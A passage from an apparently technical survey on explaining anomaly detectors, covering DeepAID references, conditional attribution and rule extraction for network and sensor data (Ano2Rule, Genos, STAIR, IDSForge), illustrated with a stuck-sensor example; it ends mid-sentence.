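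To test ARCANA, Roelofs and colleagues added a steadily growing error to one turbine's wind-speed readings in public wind-farm data with 55 measurements per turbine. ARCANA gave the wind-speed sensor a much higher importance than any other feature. Ranking by raw error did not single out the sensor, because many other features had large errors too. This is the stuck-sensor problem on a real machine, but the test covers only one artificial fault, of the kind the method assumes.

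### DeepAID's search for a reference

ARCANA's loss does not require the corrected reading to pass the detector, and at α = 0.64 the alarm in the example would still be on. DeepAID, which Han and colleagues built for security analysts, searches for a reading that is close to the flagged one and must pass the detector, called a reference. It presents the differences between the two readings as the explanation.

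Han and colleagues wanted explanations that match the detector, stay the same from run to run, are short, resist tampering and arrive quickly. For data in tables, where each input is a row of features, they search for the reference x* that minimises

‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀, subject to s(x*) < t and every feature staying within its valid range

The result x* is faithful to the detector because its score s(x*) must be below the threshold t. The first term is the ordinary distance from the flagged reading x, which keeps the result stable. The second term counts the changed features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

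The example shows why the count is needed. Without it, the closest reading that passes is (3.6, 4.16, 3.12), at a distance of 1, which changes all three sensors, sensor 2 the most. If only one feature may change, sensor 1 has to rise to 4.67, at a distance of 1.67.

An exact search over combinations of features would take too long, so DeepAID approximates it:

1. Start at the flagged reading, or at a random point very near it if tampering is a concern.
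2. Take a gradient step that lowers the score while staying close to the flagged reading. The pressure to lower the score stops just below the threshold.
3. Multiply each feature's gradient by its value, keep the change to the feature with the highest result, and reset the others.
4. Repeat, 20 times by default. Add up the importance of each feature over the rounds and report the top K.

The third step can go wrong. Applying the published formula to the stuck sensor's flagged reading gives products of −10.8, 18.4 and 10.4, so DeepAID would keep the change to sensor 2. Later rounds or a different scaling of the data might correct this, but the shortcut has the same weakness as a saliency map.

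Sequences of log messages need a different search, because a message cannot change by a small amount. DeepAID first checks whether the newest message caused the alarm. It concludes so if changing the earlier messages would do little to make the sequence look normal and the network gave a different message a high probability. It then replaces the newest message with the most probable one. Otherwise it looks for a replacement among the earlier messages. In one sequence from a distributed file system, it replaced a final "failed to transfer block" with a routine message about a block's responder terminating. In another, it replaced the first message, an update to the system's map of blocks, with "receiving block". Han and colleagues think this second sequence was abnormal because the map changed with no block operation before it.

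DeepAID's test case for graphs was GLGV, a detector that looks for intruders moving through a company's network. GLGV turns each login link between two machines or accounts into a vector. DeepAID finds a normal vector nearby, then searches for a real pair of nodes whose link has a similar vector and passes the detector. In an illustrative example, GLGV flags a link from an ordinary user to the server that controls the network. The reference is a link from the administrator to the same server, which suggests that the user has gained the administrator's access.

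To compare DeepAID with other methods, Han and colleagues replaced the features each method had selected and counted how many anomalies then passed as normal. On the network detector Kitsune, DeepAID flipped roughly nine in ten anomalies using 10 of the detector's 100 or so features, and with that many features it beat every other method by more than 50%. This measure favours DeepAID because its search is designed to flip the verdict. LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, were also at a disadvantage because they explained a classifier trained to imitate the detector. DeepAID gave consistent results in repeated runs and was at least 100 times faster than every other method except DeepLIFT. It needs the detector's gradients, so it would not suit the owner of a vendor system that doesn't expose them.

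### Storing what operators say

Operators often recognise an event from its explanation, but that knowledge is lost if they can only close the alarm. Han and colleagues added the Distiller to keep it. When an operator labels an explained alarm, for instance as "scanning", the Distiller stores the label with the explanation and looks for similar explanations in later alarms.

It divides the range of each feature's difference from the reference into 20 intervals, so an explanation with K features becomes a sequence of K states, with the most important feature first. One table stores how often each state follows another, and a second stores how often each state occurs with each label. Suppose two explanations, each with three features, share one state, and the operator has labelled only the first, as "scanning". The second then matches "scanning" with a probability of 0.33. Once the operator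 labels the second "port scan", each explanation matches its own label with a probability of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83, because the shared state has now occurred once with each label.

The Distiller was given 200 labelled examples of each of five attack types, with 15 features per explanation. It scored 0.98 on new examples, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for a random forest and 0.86 for a small neural network. Adding the Distiller to Kitsune raised the share of attacks it caught from 28% to 100% for a type missing from the examples. Storing ten false alarms cut its false positive rate from 8% to zero. With ten attack types, the rate was 0.02% for explanations of 5 features and 2.2% for explanations of 15, because longer explanations are more likely to share states that point to different labels.

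No operators took part in these tests. The feedback came from the datasets' labels, so it was always correct, whereas an analyst would sometimes be wrong. The Distiller is also limited to tabular data.

### A baseline that fits the current state

Another way to find a suitable comparison is to search records of normal operation for times when the rest of the system was in a similar state. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) do this one sensor at a time in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. For each sensor, they find the three normal time windows that best match the flagged window on all the other sensors, then replace the sensor's values in the flagged window with those from each normal window in turn. The sensor's attribution is the average fall in the anomaly score.

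In the stuck-sensor example, sensors 2 and 3 match a healthy machine at load 10, so the method replaces sensor 1's reading of 3 with 8, and the score falls by 9. If the records cover every load, the attributions for the three sensors are 9.00, 4.79 and 2.38. These equal the reconstruction-based contributions exactly, because the best-matching normal value is also the one that lowers this score the most. Conditional attribution can therefore be seen as extending Alcala and Qin's idea to detectors that have no formula for the best change.

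Irrelevant fluctuations make it unreliable to match windows directly when each contains 50 time steps from dozens of sensors. Mishra and colleagues therefore compress the windows before matching them, using either a variational autoencoder (VAE) or UMAP, which maps data to fewer dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together.

They tested both versions on two datasets: SWaT, which includes recorded attacks on a small-scale water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, and MSDS, which has measurements from a distributed computing system. The table gives the average share of the truly affected features that each method ranked near the top. ShaTS, the strongest rival, is a Shapley method for time series.

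| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 | 0.915 |
| Conditional, VAE | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.948 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.638 | 0.956 |

The advantage over ShaTS on SWaT held for all five types of detector that Mishra and colleagues tried. MSDS is a much easier test because the version they used has only 10 variables, although they call it high-dimensional. Three guesses therefore cover 30% of the variables.

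Results on SWaT varied widely around the average. In one attack on a water-level sensor, the VAE version gave that sensor 95% of the attribution, but in 14 of the 36 attacks listed, it put none of the manipulated components in the top three. Explaining one window took about 22 seconds. The comparison also leaves out the alternative that needs the least computation, ranking by raw reconstruction error.

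The most relevant test of baselines compares matched windows with randomly chosen normal ones. Mishra and colleagues show heatmaps in which random windows spread the attribution over several uninvolved sensors, while matched windows concentrate it on the right one. They give no overall figures for this comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the matching.

They also applied the method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. It found the sensors where they had injected artificial faults, and process engineers confirmed the sensor groups it identified in nearly all of the anomalies they evaluated, though the paper does not give the number.

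### When several repairs are equally small

The idea of a smallest change assumes that one change is smaller than the rest. Alcala and Qin illustrate the failure of contribution plots with three variables that normally satisfy a single equation. If variable 3 is faulty, the plot can point to variable 1 instead. The reconstruction-based contributions, however, are identical for all three variables, because changing any one of them can restore the equation. Alcala and Qin's proof rules out a healthy sensor ranking above the faulty one, but it allows ties. The stuck sensor does not tie with the others because two healthy sensors agree on the load.

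Even then, the answer can depend on the threshold. If the threshold in the example were 7 instead of 4, either raising sensor 1 or lowering sensor 2 by 0.59 would clear the alarm. At a threshold of 8, the smaller repair would be to sensor 2.

Alcala and Qin carry each repair through to the lowest possible score instead of stopping at the threshold. This solves the second problem but not the first. For true ties, it is probably best to show the operator every repair of about the same size. Someone who knows the machine is at load 10 can choose between them at once, even though the detector cannot.

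This comparison is harder when a fault has spread. In the attack on sensor AIT504 described earlier, the alarm came only after part of the plant had shut down, and by then there may be no small change that would make the reading normal. Han and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make many features slightly abnormal so that the explanation is too long to be useful.

### Repairs that could not happen

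The reading (4.67, 4.8, 3.6) passes the detector, but a healthy machine would not produce it at any load. DeepAID's search stops just inside the threshold, so its references have this problem. An engineer who recalibrated sensor 1 to read 4.67 would silence the alarm but leave the sensor 3.33 too low.

This problem is worse with network data because many of Kitsune's features are statistics of the same packets over different lengths of time. Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone may therefore describe traffic that cannot exist. DeepAID keeps each feature within its own range, but the detector is its only check on whether the combination is plausible.

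Using a real normal record as the reference did poorly when Han and colleagues tried it, especially when the explanation could include only a few features. A real record usually differs from the flagged one in many small ways, so copying over a few of its values is often not enough to clear the alarm. Conditional attribution takes real values from similar moments but still inserts them one sensor at a time. When it tests sensor 2 in the example, it gives the detector (3, 2.31, 3.6), which does not fit any load either.

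Defenders can reply that an impossible reading may still help show what the detector responded to, since it only has to show where the detector's decision changes. That may be enough for whoever maintains the detector, but an operator needs a clear statement in the explanation that the reference reading is not a target.

### References from a faulty detector

A reference is normal only in the sense that the detector scores it as normal. If the training data included vibration from a worn bearing, DeepAID may present similar vibration as the healthy comparison. Bouman and Heskes showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct some extreme readings perfectly, so DeepAID could also choose one of those as the reference.

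Han and colleagues' experience suggests that a bad comparison can at least reveal the fault behind it. Some of Kitsune's false alarms had feature values around 10²⁸, where the references had values of about 1 to 10. The references were sensible, and Han and colleagues traced the wrong input values to an approximation in the code that computes the features. With exact calculations, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, and the number of attacks detected fell by only 0.17%.

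In a second case, GLGV flagged one user's link to an email server, and DeepAID's normal reference was another user's link to the same server. The comparison showed that the alarm was a mistake, because both users had the same privileges and their links should have received the same result. Han and colleagues found that GLGV's vectors did not represent the network well enough, and they fixed the false alarm by training the vectors for longer and on longer paths through the graph.

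In both cases the analysts already knew that the alarm was false and what normal should look like. An operator facing an unfamiliar alarm knows neither, and would probably not notice a reference that is wrong but plausible. Han and colleagues accept that DeepAID's usefulness may depend on the operator's expertise. They also note that an attacker who poisons the detector could defeat DeepAID, because its explanations follow the detector so closely.

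## Rewriting the whole detector as rules

Attributions and references are available only after an alarm, so they are little help to someone deciding whether to deploy a detector. A network engineer can read a set of rules before the detector blocks anything, and object if, for example, one rule requires normal connections to last more than 12 seconds.

Operators can also run rules on tools they already have, such as the firewall iptables and the intrusion detection system Snort, which Li and colleagues mention in their 2023 work on rule extraction. If the extracted rules run in place of the neural network, the limit that an input broke is the actual reason for the alarm, whereas attributions and references can only describe a decision that another model made.

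The rules have to imitate the detector well. Otherwise, the operator has replaced a good detector with a readable but worse one.

### One box around each cluster

*Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, an early attempt from 2019, extracts rules from one-class support vector machines. The method sorts the normal training points into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, with a lower and an upper limit on every feature. If a box contains a point that the detector flagged, the method sorts the normal points into more clusters and draws smaller boxes, repeating this until no box contains a flagged point. The paper excludes flagged points because people may use a rule to work out how an anomaly could become normal, and the detector should classify the result as normal.

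The method identifies a box as too big when flagged points lie inside it. A one-class support vector machine usually flags some training points, because its user decides in advance roughly how much of the training data it may reject. A detector that flags one normal reading in 2,000 provides very few, and if none of them lies inside the first box, the method stops there.

A rule that limits each sensor separately can miss the stuck sensor. Suppose the machine ran at loads from 0 to 12 during training. One box around all the normal data then allows sensor 1 to read from 0 to 9.6, sensor 2 from 0 to 5.76 and sensor 3 from 0 to 4.32. The stuck reading (3, 4.8, 3.6) is within all three limits, so the rule accepts it, although the detector scores it at 9, well above the threshold of 4.

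### Splitting on the detector's own output

Li and colleagues wanted a method that needs no flagged points. Normal data often come in several groups. For example, a server may handle web pages, email and database queries, and a single box around all three kinds of traffic would also enclose a lot of space where no normal traffic occurs. The method therefore divides the data before drawing boxes.

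Their Interior Clustering Tree does the dividing. An ordinary decision tree looks for splits that separate labelled classes. With no labels available, this tree uses the detector's output f(x), treated as the probability that input x is normal. At each node it tries limits on every feature and picks the split with the largest gain:

gain = I(N) − (|Nₗ| / |N|) · I(Nₗ) − (|Nᵣ| / |N|) · I(Nᵣ), where I(N) = 2p(1 − p)

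N is the set of inputs at the node, Nₗ and Nᵣ are the two parts after the split, |N| is the number of inputs in N, and p is the average of f(x) over the set in question. Suppose a node holds 100 connections, half with an average output of 0.9 and half with 0.6. The overall average is 0.75, so I(N) = 0.375. Separating the halves gives I values of 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33, so the gain is 0.375 − 0.33 = 0.045.

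The tree stops splitting a node when only one input is left, when all the outputs are within a small distance ε of each other, or when it reaches a maximum depth. Each end point, called a leaf, then holds one group of normal data.

The gain simplifies to twice the variance between the average outputs of the two parts. A split between web and email traffic therefore gains nothing if the detector scores both as equally normal. The tree assumes that inputs with nearly the same output belong to the same group, but very different inputs can also have the same output. Li and colleagues argue for the converse, that inputs from the same group should have nearly the same output, which is plausible. In the extreme case of the stuck-sensor detector, which rebuilds every healthy reading perfectly, all the outputs are equal and the tree would never split.

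For the example, then, the split has to be chosen by hand. Sensor 2 reads 4 at a load of about 8.3, and splitting there gives these boxes:

| Normal data in the box | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loads | 0 to 9.6 | 0 to 5.76 | 0 to 4.32 |
| Sensor 2 at most 4 | 0 to 6.67 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Sensor 2 above 4 | 6.67 to 9.6 | 4 to 5.76 | 3 to 4.32 |

In the stuck reading, sensor 2 shows 4.8, so the last row applies. When sensor 2 is above 4, sensor 1 should be between 6.67 and about 9.6, but here it shows 3, far below that range. An engineer can understand this rule without knowing anything about autoencoders.

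### Pushing the faces outward

Boxes that fit the training data this tightly would flag harmless noise. At load 8.4 the healthy readings are (6.72, 4.03, 3.02). If noise lowers sensor 2 to 3.95, the reading goes to the low-load box, where 6.72 is too high for sensor 1, so the rules flag it. The detector's score for the same reading is only about 0.005.

Li and colleagues therefore widen each box until it meets the detector's own boundary. Their algorithm, Compositional Boundary Exploration, only has to query the detector, so it works for any type of model. It treats one feature at a time:

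1. Draw the smallest box around the inputs in the leaf that the detector passes.
2. Pick several random points on a face of the box, for instance where sensor 1 is at its lower limit. Li and colleagues call these points explorers.
3. Scatter more points around each explorer, just outside the face, and keep those that the detector finds least normal.
4. Estimate the slope of the detector's output from an explorer e and a kept point ê. The next explorer starts from their midpoint and takes a step of size η towards lower normality: (e + ê)/2 − η · sign(slope).
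5. Repeat until the detector flags a point. The position of that point becomes the feature's new limit.
6. If no flagged point turns up within a set number of rounds, check how much the output has changed. If it has hardly changed, drop the limit, because the feature seems not to matter in this leaf. Otherwise use the last point reached.

The final rule for a leaf combines the tree's splits with the limits from this search, and still accepts everything in the original box. An input is normal if it satisfies at least one rule, and an anomaly otherwise.

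In the example, suppose the search lowers sensor 1 and leaves the other two sensors alone. The detector raises an alarm once sensor 1 is below about 6.27 if the other two show load 12, but only below 3.33 if they show load 8.33. The stuck reading fails both limits. The new limit depends on where the explorers start, although the preference for the least normal points favours the stricter value.

### Tests on network traffic

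Li and colleagues tested the method on an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, which scores inputs by how few random splits isolate them. They trained each on the normal traffic in three public datasets, with 30 to 80 features per connection. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contain simulated attacks on computer networks, and TON-IoT covers networks of internet-connected devices.

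The main measure was fidelity, the share of test inputs that the rules and the detector classify the same way. It ranged from 0.896 to 1.00 over the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and exceeded 0.99 in seven of them. The five comparison methods also learned only from normal data, and the table gives their fidelity to the autoencoder.

| Method | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
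| Boxes around clusters (the 2019 method) | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.150 |
| Greedy decision tree | 0.533 | 0.582 | 0.975 |
| Trustee, a tree method for security models | 0.487 | 0.516 | 0.477 |
| LIME, combined over many inputs | 0.692 | 0.584 | 0.697 |
| Knowledge distillation into a tree | 0.578 | 0.507 | 0.082 |
| Tree and boundary search | 0.984 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Most of these competing methods failed because they had few examples of inputs that the detector flagged. On TON-IoT, the distilled tree classified nearly everything as normal, catching 3% of attacks while passing 99.9% of normal traffic.

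The new rules caught at least 94.6% of the attacks in every combination of detector and dataset. For the variational autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they passed only 82.7% of normal traffic, although the paper's text gives 97% as the lowest rate. On TON-IoT, they wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 2.9% of normal traffic, depending on the detector. At those rates, a network with a million normal connections a day would have at least 12,000 false alarms daily.

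Contaminated training data did little harm in most cases. When Li and colleagues mixed in up to 10% random noise or mislabelled attacks, 36 of 40 fidelity scores stayed above 0.95. The lowest score was 0.51, for the isolation forest with 10% random noise.

They also removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. Without the boundary search, fidelity fell from 0.986 to 0.965 on CIC-IDS2017 and from 0.984 to 0.065 on TON-IoT. The paper doesn't explain the drop on TON-IoT, and it is hard to think of a reason for it. TON-IoT has 309,086 normal records and 893,006 attacks. If the test set held a fifth of the normal records and all of the attacks, 6.47% of its records would be normal, and a rule set that flagged nothing would have a fidelity of about 0.065. But the search only widens boxes, so the rules without it would still flag every attack that the full method flags. The figure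 may come from a mistake in the experiment, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

Removing the tree instead had little effect. A single widened rule for all the data had a fidelity of 0.974 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.978 on TON-IoT, so splitting the data into groups added at most about one percentage point. Most attacks in these datasets probably fall outside the normal range of at least one feature. The stuck sensor stays within the normal range of every feature, so detecting it requires the split.

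### Reading a rule against an attack

To show that the rules make sense to people, Li and colleagues compared several attacks with the rules from a one-class support vector machine. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a victim with traffic. One such connection broke three limits:

| Feature | Rule for normal traffic | Value in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size | above 101.68 | 57.33 |
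| Mean time between packets | above 0.063 | 0.00063 |
| Duration of the connection | above 12.61 | 0.00126 |

One would expect a flood to have small packets, a very high rate and short connections. However, Li and colleagues wrote the "human understanding" column themselves, and they admit that it may be subjective and may not reflect what security experts in general think. They describe a procedure for having an expert judge each explanation, and say they were arranging tests with the security department of the technology company Tencent.

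It is also easy to explain an attack after seeing its label. A stricter test is whether the rules describe normal traffic anywhere else. The rule that a scanning attack broke requires more than 120 packets per connection, but an ordinary lookup of a web address takes about two. Other leaves might accept such lookups. If none does, the detector was trained on an unusually narrow kind of traffic, and an engineer could discover this before deployment by reading the rules.

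### Gaussian boundaries and Ano2Rule

Two later papers by overlapping groups changed parts of the method. *Dissect Black Box* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) still splits on the detector's output, using a Segmentation Clustering Decision Tree (SCD-Tree), but replaces the boundary search. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction together with its uncertainty, in each leaf. For each feature, the model predicts how normal the detector would rate values inside and somewhat beyond the observed range. The longest interval predicted to be normal with little uncertainty becomes the feature's limits.

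Adding the Gaussian boundaries to the tree raised fidelity to an autoencoder from 0.843 to 0.943. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these boundaries with the boundary search, so it is unclear whether they improve on it. On CIC-IDS data, the tree with Gaussian boundaries had a fidelity of 0.943 for the autoencoder, 0.945 for the variational autoencoder, 0.970 for the one-class support vector machine and 0.997 for the isolation forest. The 2023 paper reported higher scores for every detector except the one-class support vector machine, though the training set-ups differed.

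Fidelity seems to depend heavily on the test set-up. The 2019 method had a fidelity of 0.07 to a one-class support vector machine in the 2023 tests on CIC-IDS2017, but 0.997 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where it beat their own method. Zhang and colleagues' worked example of an attack is unreliable because it repeats the three attack values from the 2023 paper under different feature names, which gives the attack a packet count of 0.00126.

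In *Ano2Rule* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues went back to the original tree and boundary search and added a fourth dataset, CIC-IoT, on which fidelity was lower, between 0.888 and 0.967. Simpler trees matched the detector more often in two of the four cases but caught fewer attacks. For the isolation forest, the greedy tree had a fidelity of 0.891 and caught 75% of attacks, while Ano2Rule had a fidelity of 0.888 and caught 99%. These fidelity scores are hard to interpret, because a method that caught no attacks still reached 0.889 for the autoencoder.

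Ano2Rule's main addition is to derive feature attributions and counterfactuals from the same rules. A feature's attribution is how far it lies outside the limit it broke. In the stuck-sensor example, using the boxes before widening, sensor 1 gets 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 and the other two get zero. For a counterfactual, Ano2Rule moves each offending feature inside its limits by 5% of the interval's width, so sensor 1 would have to read 6.81. This is closer to the correct value of 8 than the 4.67 that just clears the detector's threshold, because the box stays near the training data.

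However, Ano2Rule compares the changes needed to satisfy each rule and chooses the set with the lowest score, which is half the sum of the absolute changes plus half the number of changed features. Raising sensor 1 scores 2.41. The low-load box also accepts a reading of 3 on sensor 1, and lowering sensor 2 by 1 and sensor 3 by 0.75 to reach that box scores 1.88. In raw units, Ano2Rule would therefore change the readings of the two healthy sensors. If every sensor's range is first scaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.70 and 1.17, and Ano2Rule corrects the broken sensor's reading.

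In tests on TON-IoT, Li and colleagues found that erasing fewer than five of Ano2Rule's top-ranked features made the detector classify every normal input as abnormal, while more had to be erased when LIME ranked the features. Ano2Rule's counterfactuals also succeeded more often than those from DiCE, a general-purpose method, and required smaller changes. The paper's examples need checking, though, because one table lists a web attack with a mean packet size of 185.30 as breaking the rule "mean packet size at most 185.30", which it satisfies.

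### Rules on a network switch

A neural network usually runs on a server, which cannot keep up with all the traffic on a fast link. *Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the extracted rules on the switch that forwards the packets. Each rule becomes a table row with a permitted range for every feature, and the switch treats traffic that matches no row as anomalous. On the TON-IoT dataset, each of the four detectors needed only 17 to 29 rules.

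The switch handled test traffic at 100 gigabits per second, the highest rate they tried, and delayed it by about 0.74 microseconds. An efficient software detector that they cite handled 12.65 gigabits per second with a delay of 47,000 microseconds.

The main obstacle was arithmetic. Many rules limit the mean or variance of packet sizes, but the switch cannot divide. It can keep a count M of packets, a sum S of their sizes and a sum Q of the squared sizes. Genos rearranges each comparison so that no division is left:

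- mean above v: S > M · v
- variance above v: M · Q − S² > M² · v

For a limit of 101.68 on mean packet size, a connection with four packets passes if their sizes add up to more than 406.72. Genos computes these thresholds in advance for every possible packet count and stores them in the table. This makes the table longer, but it still fits because there are so few rules.

Genos can also correct false alarms without retraining the detector. An operator marks a batch of alarms as false, and Genos finds the leaves they belong to. If the limits in a leaf were too strict, it groups the alarms by the limits they broke and runs the boundary search again to produce an extra rule for each group. If the detector had flagged everything in the leaf, Genos draws a small box around the false alarms and treats everything inside it as normal. In tests that used the datasets' labels in place of an operator's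 corrections, false alarms fell as corrections accumulated, and the share of attacks caught held steady.

Cutting out a box in this way deliberately makes the rules differ from the original detector. After enough corrections, the rules become a separate detector and no longer explain the neural network. That is fine for an operator who only runs the rules, but a reviewer should not use them to judge the network.

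On TON-IoT, the rules from every detector caught every attack of all nine types, and one of the Genos examples helps to explain why. Li and colleagues looked at two scanning attempts. One broke a rule that the port number be above 1882, and the other broke a rule that it be at most 1883. Both also broke rules requiring more than 116 packets and a duration above 13. Most of the normal traffic came from MQTT, a messaging system for small devices that normally uses port 1883. Nearly any attack would stand out against traffic this uniform, so high scores here are weak evidence of how well the rules would work on an office network.

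### How many rules a person can read

Zhang and colleagues report 13 to 23 rules per detector, with an average of about three to five conditions per rule. For the autoencoder on CIC-IDS data, there are 22 rules with about 106 conditions in total, which a careful engineer could review in an afternoon.

The real number of conditions per rule may be much larger. Their algorithm sets limits on every feature in every leaf, so a single rule over 80 features could have 160 limits. Several of the reported averages are exactly 5, which suggests that they count only the splits in a tree five levels deep. In 2023, Li and colleagues recommended a depth of 15, which allows up to 32,768 leaves, but gave no rule counts for their main tests.

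An operator handling one alarm has less to read than a reviewer, because only the broken limits matter. In the example, only one limit in the whole rule set is broken.

It is also possible to make readability part of the training. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Summarization via Human Interpretable Rules*, consider a rule with 20 features almost impossible for a person to understand. Their method, STAIR, takes a batch of inputs that a detector has already judged and learns a decision tree that reproduces the verdicts with few, short rules. It tries to make this ratio as large as possible:

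Σ n(r) · (1 − entropy(r)) / (Σ L(r) + M), with both sums over all rules r

Here n(r) is the number of inputs that rule r covers, and L(r) is the number of different features the rule uses. The entropy is 0 if the detector gave all those inputs the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts are evenly mixed. A rule scores higher if it is more accurate and lower if it uses more features.

The term M stops the length penalty from ending the search too early. Suppose a split would raise the numerator from 60 to 90 and the total length from 2 to 4. With M = 0, the ratio falls from 30 to 22.5, so STAIR would reject the split. With M = 3, it rises from 12 to 12.9. STAIR starts with M at zero and increases it only until some split raises the ratio. If M were very large, length would stop mattering and STAIR would become an ordinary decision tree.

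Deng and colleagues compared STAIR with seven other rule-based methods on ten datasets and found that it needed fewer and simpler rules. For complicated data, a variant divides the inputs into regions and learns a small tree for each. STAIR learns from flagged inputs, so it needs outliers, as the 2019 method does. It therefore suits an analyst with thousands of past alarms to sort better than a reviewer with a new detector. It can also separate alarms that a list of features would group together, such as connections that are too long and connections that are too short.

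### Features that move together

All these rules limit one feature at a time, so the regions they describe are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such boxes may fit an irregular boundary badly. Correlated features often cause this problem. The example's detector passes everything within 2 units of a slanted line, a region that a box fits poorly.

The two boxes from the hand-made split are not enough. Suppose sensor 1 sticks at 6.4 while the load falls to 2, which gives the reading (6.4, 0.96, 0.72). The detector's score is 8.29, but the reading is inside the low-load box, so the rules pass it.

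In a box that spans w units of load, the corner farthest from the line scores 0.2304 × w². That stays below the threshold of 4 if w is less than about 4.17, so three boxes can cover loads from 0 to 12 without passing anything that the detector flags. If the detector allowed deviations of only 0.2 units instead of 2, covering the same loads would take 29 boxes. If the readings also varied with a second condition, such as the outdoor temperature, the boxes would have to form a grid, and there could be about 29 × 29, or 841, of them.

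Correlation between sensors can also make a rule point to the wrong one. Because the healthy sensors rise and fall together, the tree produces the same two boxes if it splits on sensor 1 at 6.67 instead of on sensor 2 at 4. But the stuck reading has 3 on sensor 1, so the new split would send it to the low-load box, where sensor 2 reads 4.8 against a limit of 4 and sensor 3 reads 3.6 against a limit of 3. Both healthy sensors would then break their limits, while sensor 1, the stuck one, would appear normal. The two trees give the same verdict on this reading and identical boxes for normal data, so an engineer could not tell from the boxes which tree to trust.

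### Engineered features

One way to handle correlated sensors is to give the detector a feature that combines them. In the example, sensor 1 divided by sensor 2 is 1.67 at any load on a healthy machine and 0.63 in the stuck reading. A single rule on this ratio could replace many of the boxes, at least when the load is high enough for the ratio to be stable. However, someone has to know in advance that the ratio matters.

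Engineered features can also make rules unreadable. "Mean packet size above 101.68" is easy to understand, but one of the Ano2Rule examples requires the variance of the time between returning packets to exceed 0.0970, and few analysts could say whether that is reasonable for their network. Rules on raw images would be even harder to interpret because a limit on one pixel means almost nothing, and Li and colleagues say their method may not apply to such data.

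The claim that firewalls can run the rules directly also depends on the features, since something has to calculate the means and variances first. For Genos, this took about 1,400 lines of switch code and 52% of the switch's arithmetic units. Genos also checks a connection only after it has sent a set number of packets or gone idle, because the statistics are incomplete until then. The 0.74-microsecond delay does not include this wait. For example, a rule that normal connections last more than 12 seconds cannot distinguish a normal connection from an attack in the first second.

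### When normal behaviour changes

Suppose the plant begins to run the machine at load 20. The healthy readings are (16, 9.6, 7.2), which are on the detector's line and score zero, but the rules would raise alarms continuously. The boundary search doesn't prevent this, because it changes one feature at a time and ends when the detector raises an alarm, soon after the reading leaves the line. For instance, if the search starts from the healthy reading at load 12 and increases only sensor 1, the detector raises an alarm when that sensor reaches about 12.9.

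The same strictness can be an advantage. The rules would also flag the extreme reading (80, 48, 36), which the autoencoder does not flag, and the plant's engineers probably want an alarm for it.

However, this can mislead a reviewer who reads the rules to learn about the detector. Because the rules set an upper limit on every sensor, the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the detector would catch such a reading. A fidelity score would reflect the difference only if the test data contained such extreme readings.

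Rules are easier to repair than a neural network. An engineer who knows about the new loads can raise three upper limits by hand. Genos makes similar changes from examples, and in its tests it removed more false alarms with fewer rule changes than retraining the detector and extracting a new tree with Trustee. Whether the rules are edited by hand or with Genos, someone has to recognise that the alarms are false.

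## Building detectors that explain themselves

An organisation that extracts rules from a neural network but keeps the network running has two models to maintain, and they will sometimes disagree. When they do, the operator reads a reason that the detector did not use. One way to avoid this is to build a detector that people can read directly, so that the detector and its explanation are the same thing.

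In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) made the general case for models that explain themselves. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be a readable model that did the same job, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for 10% of the inputs, and the user cannot tell which ones.

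Agreement on the verdicts is not enough either, because a surrogate can match them while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and found that race mattered in that model. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a linear model can depend on race even if the tool it approximates does not. In the stuck-sensor example, sensors 2 and 3 always rise and fall together on a healthy machine. A surrogate could set a limit on sensor 3 where the detector relies on sensor 2, and no amount of healthy data would reveal the difference.

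This argument applies to explanations that imitate the model, but not to a list of squared errors, which are the actual terms of an autoencoder's score, or to a DeepAID reference, which anyone can run through the detector. The last two are accurate but incomplete. Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations. A saliency map, for example, shows which part of an image affected the result, but not what the model did with it.

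Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data. But Rudin's examples are mostly classifiers trained with labels, so the claim needs separate evidence for anomaly detection.

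### Learning limits instead of a score

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection. It trains an autoencoder on normal traffic only, and the autoencoder outputs a lower and an upper limit for each feature instead of an anomaly score. In one example, a web connection has a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 forward packets. The autoencoder turns this connection into a rule that accepts mean lengths from 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 forward packets.

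Each connection has eight features describing timing, size and topology, scaled from 0 to 1. The encoder outputs the lower limit lⱼ for feature j and adds a squared number to get the upper limit uⱼ, so uⱼ is never below lⱼ. A small second network selects which features to limit, and the rule omits the others.

As with extracted rules, the hard part is choosing the size of the box. Fu and colleagues train the network on a weighted sum of five objectives:

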